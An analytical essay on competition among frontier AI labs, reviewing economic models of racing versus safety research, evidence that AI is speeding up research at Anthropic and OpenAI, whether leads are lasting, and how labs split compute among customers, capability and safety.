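*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follow-up, drops this assumption and lets both firms slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at its own steady speed, and disaster threatens only while the better firm's technology is ahead of safety research. As before, the firms earn market profits and there is no final prize. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard, a single number for the danger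 of racing, is below 0.5, two firms with equally advanced technology cannot keep to the pace of safety research, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.5 and 1, they might both race or both keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival didn't.

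In this model, if firms mainly take customers from each other, and a rival's progress lowers profit at a rate of 1.9 instead of 1, the firms gain very little when both advance. The lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so even a slight danger makes it possible for both to keep to the safe pace. But the upper threshold stays at 1. Two firms could therefore remain stuck in a race that earns them almost nothing extra, because neither wants to be the only one to slow down. The market argument is right that such firms could stay at a safe level of capability, but it doesn't follow that they would.

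### How much risk a month's delay must remove

Gan models how fast labs advance rather than where they stop. Three labs go through the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, spends 5 percent on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months. A lab that does less capability research takes longer to reach each level of capability, but knows more about safety when it gets there.

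The labs get paid at the end of the takeoff period if no catastrophe has occurred. Half of the industry's value is a prize for commercial leadership, and the three labs split the other half equally, so each gets a sixth of the total even if it loses the prize. In Gan's main case, contest sensitivity is 0.075 per month. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together therefore has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with one in three if all three arrive at once. Gan's labs care only about their average payoff, so a 55 percent chance of the whole prize is worth the same to them as 55 percent of it. The model can therefore represent either a single winner or a divided market.

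Delay gives labs more time to learn about safety. Gan measures this benefit as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. When a lab spends half of its compute on capability research, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard on its own path by 0.083, which Gan expresses as 8.3 percent a month. As the lab slows down, each further month of delay lowers the hazard by less. The lab stops slowing down when the reduction falls to its hurdle, the smallest reduction for which it would accept another month of delay.

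The hurdle has three parts. Let *r* be the monthly discount rate, *n* the number of labs, *c* the contest sensitivity and *p* the prize's share of the industry's value:

hurdle = *r* + (*n* − 1)*r* + *c*(*n* − 1)*p*

With a discount rate of 0.25 percent, three labs, a contest sensitivity of 0.075 and a prize worth half the total, this gives:

0.25 + 0.50 + 7.5 = about 8.3 percent a month

The 0.25 reflects ordinary impatience, since a lab would rather be paid sooner. The 0.50 is the hazard externality, the part of the danger that a lab ignores because it falls on its rivals, and the 7.5 comes from the contest.

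A lab that arrives a month later loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because it is paid later and about 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, or 2.75 percent in total. Slowing down protects the future profits of all three labs, but the lab counts only its own. The reduction in hazard must therefore be three times as large to persuade it, and three times 2.75 is about 8.3. Most of the 7.5 that Gan attributes to the contest exists only because this hazard externality triples the 2.5 percent loss.

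If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, slowing down doesn't change any lab's position relative to the others. The rule also protects all three labs. Another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, whereas a lab competing without the rule would need a reduction 33 times as large.

The next table shows how Gan's results change with contest sensitivity. The second column gives a lab's odds of winning the prize against one rival that arrives a year later.

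| Contest sensitivity | Odds with a year's lead | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 to 1 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half of main case | 1.6 to 1 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Main case | 2.5 to 1 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Double | 6 to 1 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | – | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs race hard in the main case even though the contest is far from winner-take-all. A lab a year ahead of both rivals would still lose the prize 45 percent of the time. Doubling the market's sensitivity to small leads adds only six points to the risk, because labs are already moving fast and cannot spend more than 95 percent of their compute on capability research. Halving that sensitivity lowers the risk by 26 points. Going by Gan's numbers, making a market slightly less sensitive to small leads could therefore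 matter more than preventing it from becoming a pure race.

The losing labs' earnings matter as much as contest sensitivity. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, each lab would keep a quarter of the total whether it won or lost. Capability research would then fall to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent, the same as when contest sensitivity is halved. The runner-up's earnings therefore weaken the race, by an amount that depends on how large they are.

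But the labs reach a superhuman system in every row of the table. Even with a contest sensitivity of zero, when the prize is awarded by lottery and speed doesn't improve a lab's chances, all three get there in about four and a half years. Gan's model assumes that every lab reaches the end, so it can't show whether labs competing for market share would stop earlier.

### How much rests on assumed numbers

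Several of Gan's main inputs come from one example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that the forecasting group published in August 2026. The example assumes three leading companies and an 18-month takeoff at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It also assumes that a government could cut that chance to around 40 percent by capping the risk each company may take. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

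Gan treats the 40 percent figure as the risk that would remain after a 12-month pause, and uses it to work out how much safety research achieves. That interpretation is Gan's own. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, an assumption that does not appear in the AI Futures Project's example.

The contest's apparent importance depends largely on the 50 percent figure, as Gan acknowledges. Gan set contest sensitivity to the value that would make labs choose 50 percent, rather than measuring it from customers or sales. Impatience and the hazard externality could explain only 0.75 of the required 8.3 percent, so Gan attributed the rest to the contest. If racing labs spent 25 percent instead, the fitted sensitivity would fall from 0.075 to 0.061 and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66 percent.

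How much of the risk is attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Competing labs face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and labs under a common rule about 6 percent, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first counts all the danger that its own research creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Neither order is more correct, because the contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects. The average of the contest's two shares is 65 percent.

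The contest explains less of the gap when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, again assuming that racing labs spend 50 percent on capability research. The contest now accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, or 44 percent on average. By Gan's formula, a year's lead would improve a lab's odds against a rival to only about 1.12 to 1, which is nearly even, yet the labs spend as much on capability research as before.

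If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, labs would devote more than half of their compute to capability research even with no contest. A month's delay would reduce the hazard so little that impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to rule it out. This is a problem for anyone who blames the race on belief in a final prize, because labs that think the danger is small will hurry even if they expect no prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates were not specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than AI development in general.

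Safety progress can make labs go faster too. In Gan's main case, if safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less danger, each month of delay would prevent less harm, so the labs would raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute. That would bring the risk back up to 66 percent, cancelling about a quarter of the improvement.

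Gan's model leaves out the money labs earn from customers before the takeoff period ends, which is perhaps its most serious omission for the market argument. Chips that serve customers bring in nothing in the model, so a lab loses no sales by moving them to research. A real lab that gave half its chips to research would turn paying customers away, or at least charge them more. Counting this revenue could slow the labs down, but it could also speed them up, because a better AI system starts earning as soon as it goes on sale.

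Competition can lower the reward for building a better AI model. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers and their energy use. As both developers expand, revenue grows more slowly with capability, so each gains less from advancing further and becomes more sensitive to the price of energy. But if potential demand is large enough, what customers will pay still mostly determines how capable the developers make their AI models.

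Fudenberg and Koh include customer revenue, but they chose their share sensitivities for illustration, and real ones are hard to estimate. For example, Anthropic leads OpenAI among businesses, even though their best public models tie on both list price and Epoch AI's capability index. Either customers respond to qualities that the index doesn't measure, or something other than quality keeps them from switching. If something other than quality keeps them, a lab could fall slightly behind without losing many customers, so it would have less reason to rush the next model.

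## Whether the lead in AI is a lasting prize or a temporary advantage

In Tan's and Gan's models, labs race harder when the losers keep less, so the danger depends on what a lead is worth and how long it lasts. If rivals catch up within months, the lab in second place loses some sales but carries on. If the leader can use its lead to pull further ahead, second place might soon be worth nothing.

### How rivals catch up

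*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes the fullest case that leads are temporary. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, but many of its examples involve companies. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

A company can help its rivals just by releasing a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so other labs could invest in it with more confidence. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

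Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation. They send the model a huge number of questions, record its answers and train their own model to imitate them. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented such campaigns by the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which held more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation can keep a follower close behind the leader but is less likely to put it in front, because imitation teaches a model little once its answers match the leader's.

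Chinese labs have stayed close behind American labs for years. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, as saying in late 2025 that China was behind the United States "but not by years". The gap sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened, but a year later the best Chinese open-weight models were still only months behind.

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI spreads more easily than some other technologies, through research papers, access to rivals' products and researchers who change employers. They acknowledge that the makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-making machines have kept their leads for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers learn on the job.

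But AI now needs enormous investment too. A newcomer that knew all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's methods would still lack the chips to use them. This expense protects the biggest labs more from newcomers than from each other.

### Whether customers stay

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join a social network because their friends are there, for example, but an AI assistant can write a good letter for someone whose friends all use a different assistant. Arbel and Tokson find few network effects in AI that would let the first company to market stay dominant, and they note that labs change places on the leaderboards every month.

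User numbers show no single winner so far. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said a month later that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. A monthly count includes people who don't open the app every week, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the two numbers suggest. The totals don't show how many people are counted in both.

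Revenue has shifted faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company would overtake a rival with ten times its revenue in two to two and a half years. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI, although OpenAI had started earlier and had far more individual users.

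That history doesn't guarantee that switching will stay easy. OpenAI has introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, and a company might hesitate to replace an agent that had handled its invoices for a year. OpenAI also lets outside developers launch their own products inside ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's users attract developers and the developers' products keep users there, ChatGPT will have the network effect that AI assistants have mostly lacked.

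Easy switching can make leads temporary and still give labs a reason to rush for them. When customers can leave at any time, a lab that falls behind can win them back later, but it loses them quickly in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a small lead then captures a large share of the market, and firms push the technology further.

### How a lead could grow

The case for a lasting lead rests on recursive self-improvement. If the best model gives its owner the most help in building the next one, rivals with weaker models might fall further behind with each new model.

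Rapid progress alone does not have this effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks their time horizons, a measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

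Suppose two labs both keep up that pace, with one 3.6 months behind the other. Both improve extremely fast, but the trailing lab stays 3.6 months behind, and its time horizon stays half as long as the leader's.

Self-improvement could widen a leading lab's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B, and each makes one unit of progress a month. A then builds an AI that raises its pace to ten units a month. B builds an equally good AI six months later. By then A has gained another 60 units, which would have taken five years at the old pace, so B's best model is far worse than A's even though B is still six months behind. If the AI had only doubled A's pace, the gap would be 12 units, or one year of progress at the old pace.

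Whether A's lead lasts depends on what happens during those six months. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement could produce a durable advantage if its returns were exponential, but they doubt the returns will be. Technologies usually become harder to improve. Each improvement in model quality has also required multiplying the compute, so electricity and chips might limit even a lab with plenty of good ideas. If A slows down for any of these reasons, B catches up.

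Labs can also use their strongest, unreleased models for research. Rivals can't distill a model they can't query, and they may not find out that a new method works, whereas the release of OpenAI's o1 showed them that one did. Examples of fast imitation are therefore weaker evidence of how quickly rivals could match AI used for research than of how quickly they could match products. Researchers who change jobs could still take the ideas to rival labs.

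### Anthropic's faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times.

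The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR gave two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other labs do.

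METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, so it evidently thinks rivals could still use what it has learned.

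A doubling of Anthropic's speed doesn't show that its lead over other labs is growing. METR compared the company with its own past, and a lab can speed up because it is catching up. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this may have happened. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from the same advance in training, made a year later.

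If so, METR measured an idea spreading from one lab to another. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the current acceleration counts against this explanation, but its reasons are redacted. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, so both explanations could be partly right.

The acceleration may also cover fewer skills than a single index suggests. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and labs can easily train models by trial and error. Those skills are useful for AI research, but it is less clear that they are enough to run a company or outwit a government.

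Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. But in a private version that METR read, the company considered it plausible that AI had already more than doubled that speed (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

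On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The announcement concerns Anthropic's speed rather than its position against OpenAI or Google.

### How far better research AI can carry a lab

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the compute used to train it. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

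Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

research output = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling research output takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and thinks the figure may now be about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

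Under the same formula, however, a leader gains only a limited advantage from having a better AI than its rival. Suppose the leader's AI multiplies its researchers' labor by ten and the rival's AI by only five. If the labs are otherwise equal, the rival still does research at 71 percent of the leader's speed. With twice the leader's compute for experiments, it would keep pace. A lab with more chips could therefore make up for a weaker AI.

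This protection would weaken if AI learned to get more out of each experiment, or if labor mattered more than it does in Cotra's formula. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, which would help most in judging whether a lead can keep growing.

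### The sudden improvement at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

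The old rate may have been unusually slow. According to gw's comments on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research, along with computing power it had been unable to exploit. On this account, much of the sudden improvement came from that backlog, and loss would fall more slowly once it ran out. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

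Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model useful, because it measures only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. A rival that matched OpenAI's loss could still have a much weaker model.

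Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and that curve also falls over time. Comparing the two curves does not show which lab is ahead, because loss depends on the test text and on how each model splits text into pieces. Mowshowitz (2026) had raised this problem in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* a few days before Anthropic published its curve.

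Together, METR's findings and the loss data make it likely that AI is speeding up research inside at least one frontier lab. They are much weaker evidence that any lab is gaining a lead the others can't close. Catching up after falling behind could plausibly explain both Anthropic's acceleration and OpenAI's.

### From a growing lead to a decisive strategic advantage

A lab has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is so large that it could prevent all others from catching up or resisting. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which described a level of technology sufficient for "complete world domination". In a passage the Lowy Institute quotes, Wang says an AI might provide this advantage by crippling an opponent's military command through cyberattacks, or by improving itself until no one could close its owner's scientific lead.

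Wang doubts that either would work for long enough. If American labs built a superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, so the advantage would have to be decisive almost at once. The United States built the atomic bomb first but could not keep others from getting it. In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen adds that being first with the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War. It is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made as much difference in the Cold War, which suggests that a short lead is worth most to someone who is already fighting and ready to use it.

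To last, a lead in AI research must also become a lead in physical power. An AI might design a better chip quickly, but someone would still have to build the factory to make it. Arbel and Tokson point out that many nuclear weapons systems are not connected to networks, so even a far superior AI might be unable to disable them. In their view, a country could secure a lasting victory in an AI arms race only by conquering its competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. A company would find this even harder, because its offices and data centers are in the territory of a government that has an army and could seize them if it recognized the danger in time.

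To keep the prize, the winner must also control its AI. Alexander, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, argues that control is least likely if an AI goes from slightly above human level to godlike powers overnight, which is also the scenario where the lead would be largest. Its developers would have no chance to test and correct one version before the next replaced it. A slower takeoff would give them time to fix mistakes but would also let their rivals catch up.

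This argument leaves open a middle case, in which a lead of six months or a year is long enough to keep a powerful AI under control but too short for rivals to respond. How likely this is depends on how quickly AI can turn research into weapons, money or political influence, and METR's measurements are not direct evidence about that.

A lab could also lose nearly everything to a rival that had no decisive strategic advantage. If the leader's AI did every kind of office work better and more cheaply, customers might abandon the second lab's products even though its engineers were only a few months behind. Losing those customers would be enough to produce the payoffs in Tan's model. But the second lab could recover if it had enough money to survive until it caught up, whereas a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent it from catching up.

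### Acting on a small chance of a final prize

A lab may race for a lasting prize even if it thinks one is unlikely. In Tan's example, a lab deploys a risky AGI whenever being first is worth at least 12.5 more than being second. Suppose its leaders see a 98 percent chance that first and second place will be worth the same, and a 2 percent chance that the winner will gain a permanent monopoly worth 1,000 and leave the other lab with nothing. Being first is then worth 20 more in expectation, so evidence that leads are usually temporary would not be enough to stop the lab from deploying.

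Lab leaders' public statements are consistent with a belief that the stakes are high, but not always with a belief that there will be a single winner. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it has AI that improves AI. Yet Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, and Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided. People can hold all of these views if they fear both the technology and what would happen to a company that gave it up while its rivals continued.

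In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe essays in which chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman predict AGI within a few years and warn of an existential threat to America's future if China builds it first. AI companies have used the same warning to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data, so they would have a reason to repeat it even if they did not believe it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign in 2025 that China's government was racing toward AGI, which it had not made a national priority. In their account, the race was between American companies, which used China to justify it.

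American officials have been inconsistent about what winning would mean. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. But it also says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. That is close to defining victory as market share, which a country can lose one year and regain the next. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke likewise thought the Trump administration cared less about AGI than about keeping American technology dominant worldwide.

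Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment between humans and AI. Arbel and Tokson warn that such talk can create the race it describes, because each side treats the other's investment as proof that it was right to hurry.

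## How competition for customers feeds capability research

Competition for customers can lead a lab to do the research that could win the race to superhuman systems, even if the lab expects no prize for winning. A stronger model attracts customers and investors, their money buys compute, and the lab uses part of that compute to train the next model.

### From sales to chips

Anthropic went through this cycle very quickly in 2026. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts its revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. In May investors bought $65 billion of new shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Fortune (2026) called their demand relentless. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion on hand, which suggests that revenue from customers had covered most of its spending.

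Much of the revenue goes into compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter, about half of its revenue. The research firm Sacra puts third-quarter spending at $9.9 billion, or 58 percent of revenue. An operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to expensive short-term rentals. About $2 billion of charges for matching donations also contributed. Anthropic evidently preferred paying high prices to going without the chips, but these figures don't show whether it wanted them for customers or for research.

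OpenAI has relied more on sales it expects to make later. In 2025 it took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which uses audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public. Investors will cover such a gap if they expect future customers to repay them. Labs can also finance capability research without selling AI. Investors funded Safe Superintelligence when it had no customers, and Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their other businesses.

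Anthropic orders most of its compute years before using it, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at $81 billion in November, and Williams thinks it must grow to hundreds of billions to recoup the spending. Anthropic would struggle to sell that much with today's models, so even an owner who cared only about money would want stronger ones. If demand fell short, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips and might use the idle ones for research. That could speed up capability research until a lack of money slowed it down.

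Sales also seem to depend on how a lab's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but rose only 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on a period when Anthropic's models had quality problems and OpenAI had released an impressive model, though others blame the season. If Mowshowitz is right, relative quality affects sales more than Anthropic's lead over an equally capable OpenAI would suggest.

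Commercial success can move chips from a weaker developer to a stronger one. SpaceX trains its own Grok models but also rents out chips, and Forlini reports that Anthropic has signed deals with it for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. But Anthropic warned investors that its other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could put their own need for compute first.

Labs can't keep expanding their compute this fast indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Once the leading labs have most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as it does, however much money they have.

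### Three uses for the same chips

A lab can use a chip to serve customers, make its models stronger or make them safer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how one lab might divide its compute among these uses. Gan assumes that a lab at full speed gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

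During the takeoff period, capability advances at this pace:

pace = research ability of the current model × √(compute for capability research)

If the lab moved half of its capability research chips to serving customers, the pace at a given date and level of capability would fall to 71 percent of what it was. The takeoff period would last 22 months instead of 18. The lab's compute is growing, so the slower lab would have more chips by the time it reached the later stages. Without that growth, the period would last more than 25 months.

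Customers benefit from both chips and better models:

value to customers = √(model quality × compute for customers)

Gan assumes that model quality and research ability both rise tenfold over the period. The same number of chips serving customers then produces about 3.2 times as much value, and the same number of research chips produces ten times as much progress. Serving customers and training better models compete for a lab's chips in any given month, but they support each other over a year or two because a better model makes every chip that later serves customers more useful.

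In the main case of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), safety research benefits less because stronger models speed up capability research but not safety research. That may be too pessimistic. Gan notes Amodei's argument that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Serving customers may also help safety research. Gan assumes that half of the safety learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from studying models already in use.

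Serving customers could also slow the race by using chips that would otherwise be available for capability research. In an example from the AI Futures Project, regulators require a lab to give at least 70 percent of its compute to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The takeoff period would then last about 33 months, according to Gan's formula.

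Any extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Suppose a regulator allows customers to lose 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise get during the takeoff period. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, the customers' share can fall from 45 to 35 percent and safety's can rise from 5 to 15 percent. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent without delaying any advance. Doing most of the extra safety research early lowers it to 51 percent for the same total loss to customers, because they give up less value when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

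Taking the chips from capability research delays better models, but the delay is shorter when research already has a lot of compute, because each extra chip adds less to its speed. Taking one percentage point of the compute delays them by 0.11 months if research has half of the compute and by 0.09 months if it has 65 percent. Gan concludes that once capability research has more than 64 percent of the compute, it is the cheaper source of extra safety compute, even if customers could use every chip that research would free by finishing sooner.

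Gan assumes that the lab's compute grows by the same amount however many customers it serves. A real lab that served fewer customers would have less revenue to buy chips with. Taking chips from customers could therefore also slow capability research later, which Gan's comparison leaves out.

### What Anthropic's accounts count

Anthropic appears to be above 64 percent. Gan calculates from the company's October 2026 registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to other uses. The minimum for 2025 was 62 percent.

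The 73 percent covers much more than training stronger models. It includes research, model development, and use of Claude by employees and free users. Some of the research is safety work. The figure is also a share of dollars rather than chips. Gan accepts that the true share for capability research could be below 64 percent.

Anthropic may not know the exact split. In the filing, it describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says it assesses the pool as a whole rather than by workload. Its only figure for safety, about 6 percent of research compute, comes from best-effort labels for one week in 2026. Safety's share of all compute was presumably smaller.

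Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year. If Gan's percentages apply to that total, paying customers used at most $2.4 billion of compute and brought in about $16.3 billion in revenue, nearly seven dollars for each dollar of compute they used. At least $6.5 billion went to compute for other uses, which revenue from sales could easily cover.

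Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was only about $4.5 billion. As sales grew rapidly, the minimum share of its compute going to uses other than serving paying customers rose, so the growth in sales probably paid for more research as well as more service.

Comparable figures are scarce. Gan cites estimates from Epoch AI for both companies, and the table sets them beside the limits from Anthropic's filing.

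| Developer | Period | Share of compute | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

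Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, but not how each company divides it.

The table's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Anthropic is racing harder. OpenAI's figures count running ChatGPT for people who don't pay as serving customers, whereas free use of Claude falls within Anthropic's 73 percent. The companies also account differently for models sold through cloud providers. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on Amazon's and Google's services, but OpenAI did not pay for the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that these chips may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own compute. Adding that quarter would lower OpenAI's research share in 2025 from 50 to 40 percent.

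Research spending can also grow while its share of the total shrinks. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Based on the shares in the table, its spending on research compute rose from about $5.1 billion to $8.2 billion, even though the share spent on serving customers rose from a quarter to half.

A pledge of a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share of a lab's total as the lab grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to research on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute then grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A fifth of what OpenAI was running at the end of 2023 would have been about 1 percent of what it was running two years later, though the pledge may also have covered chips it had ordered but not received.

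### Selling products or racing

A lab that only wants customers might spend as large a share of its budget on research as a lab racing to build a superhuman system, and nobody could then tell the two apart from their accounts. Suppose labs A and B each spend $7 billion on research and $3 billion on compute for customers. Lab A cares only about profit and hopes that the model it is developing will bring in five times as many customers next year. Lab B cares only about building a superhuman system first and serves customers because it needs their money.

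A low research share would be just as ambiguous, since a lab might serve as many customers as possible this year to pay for a very large training run next year. Some of what Gan counts outside paying customers is also clearly commercial, such as free use, which companies offer partly because some of the people who try a product will later pay for it.

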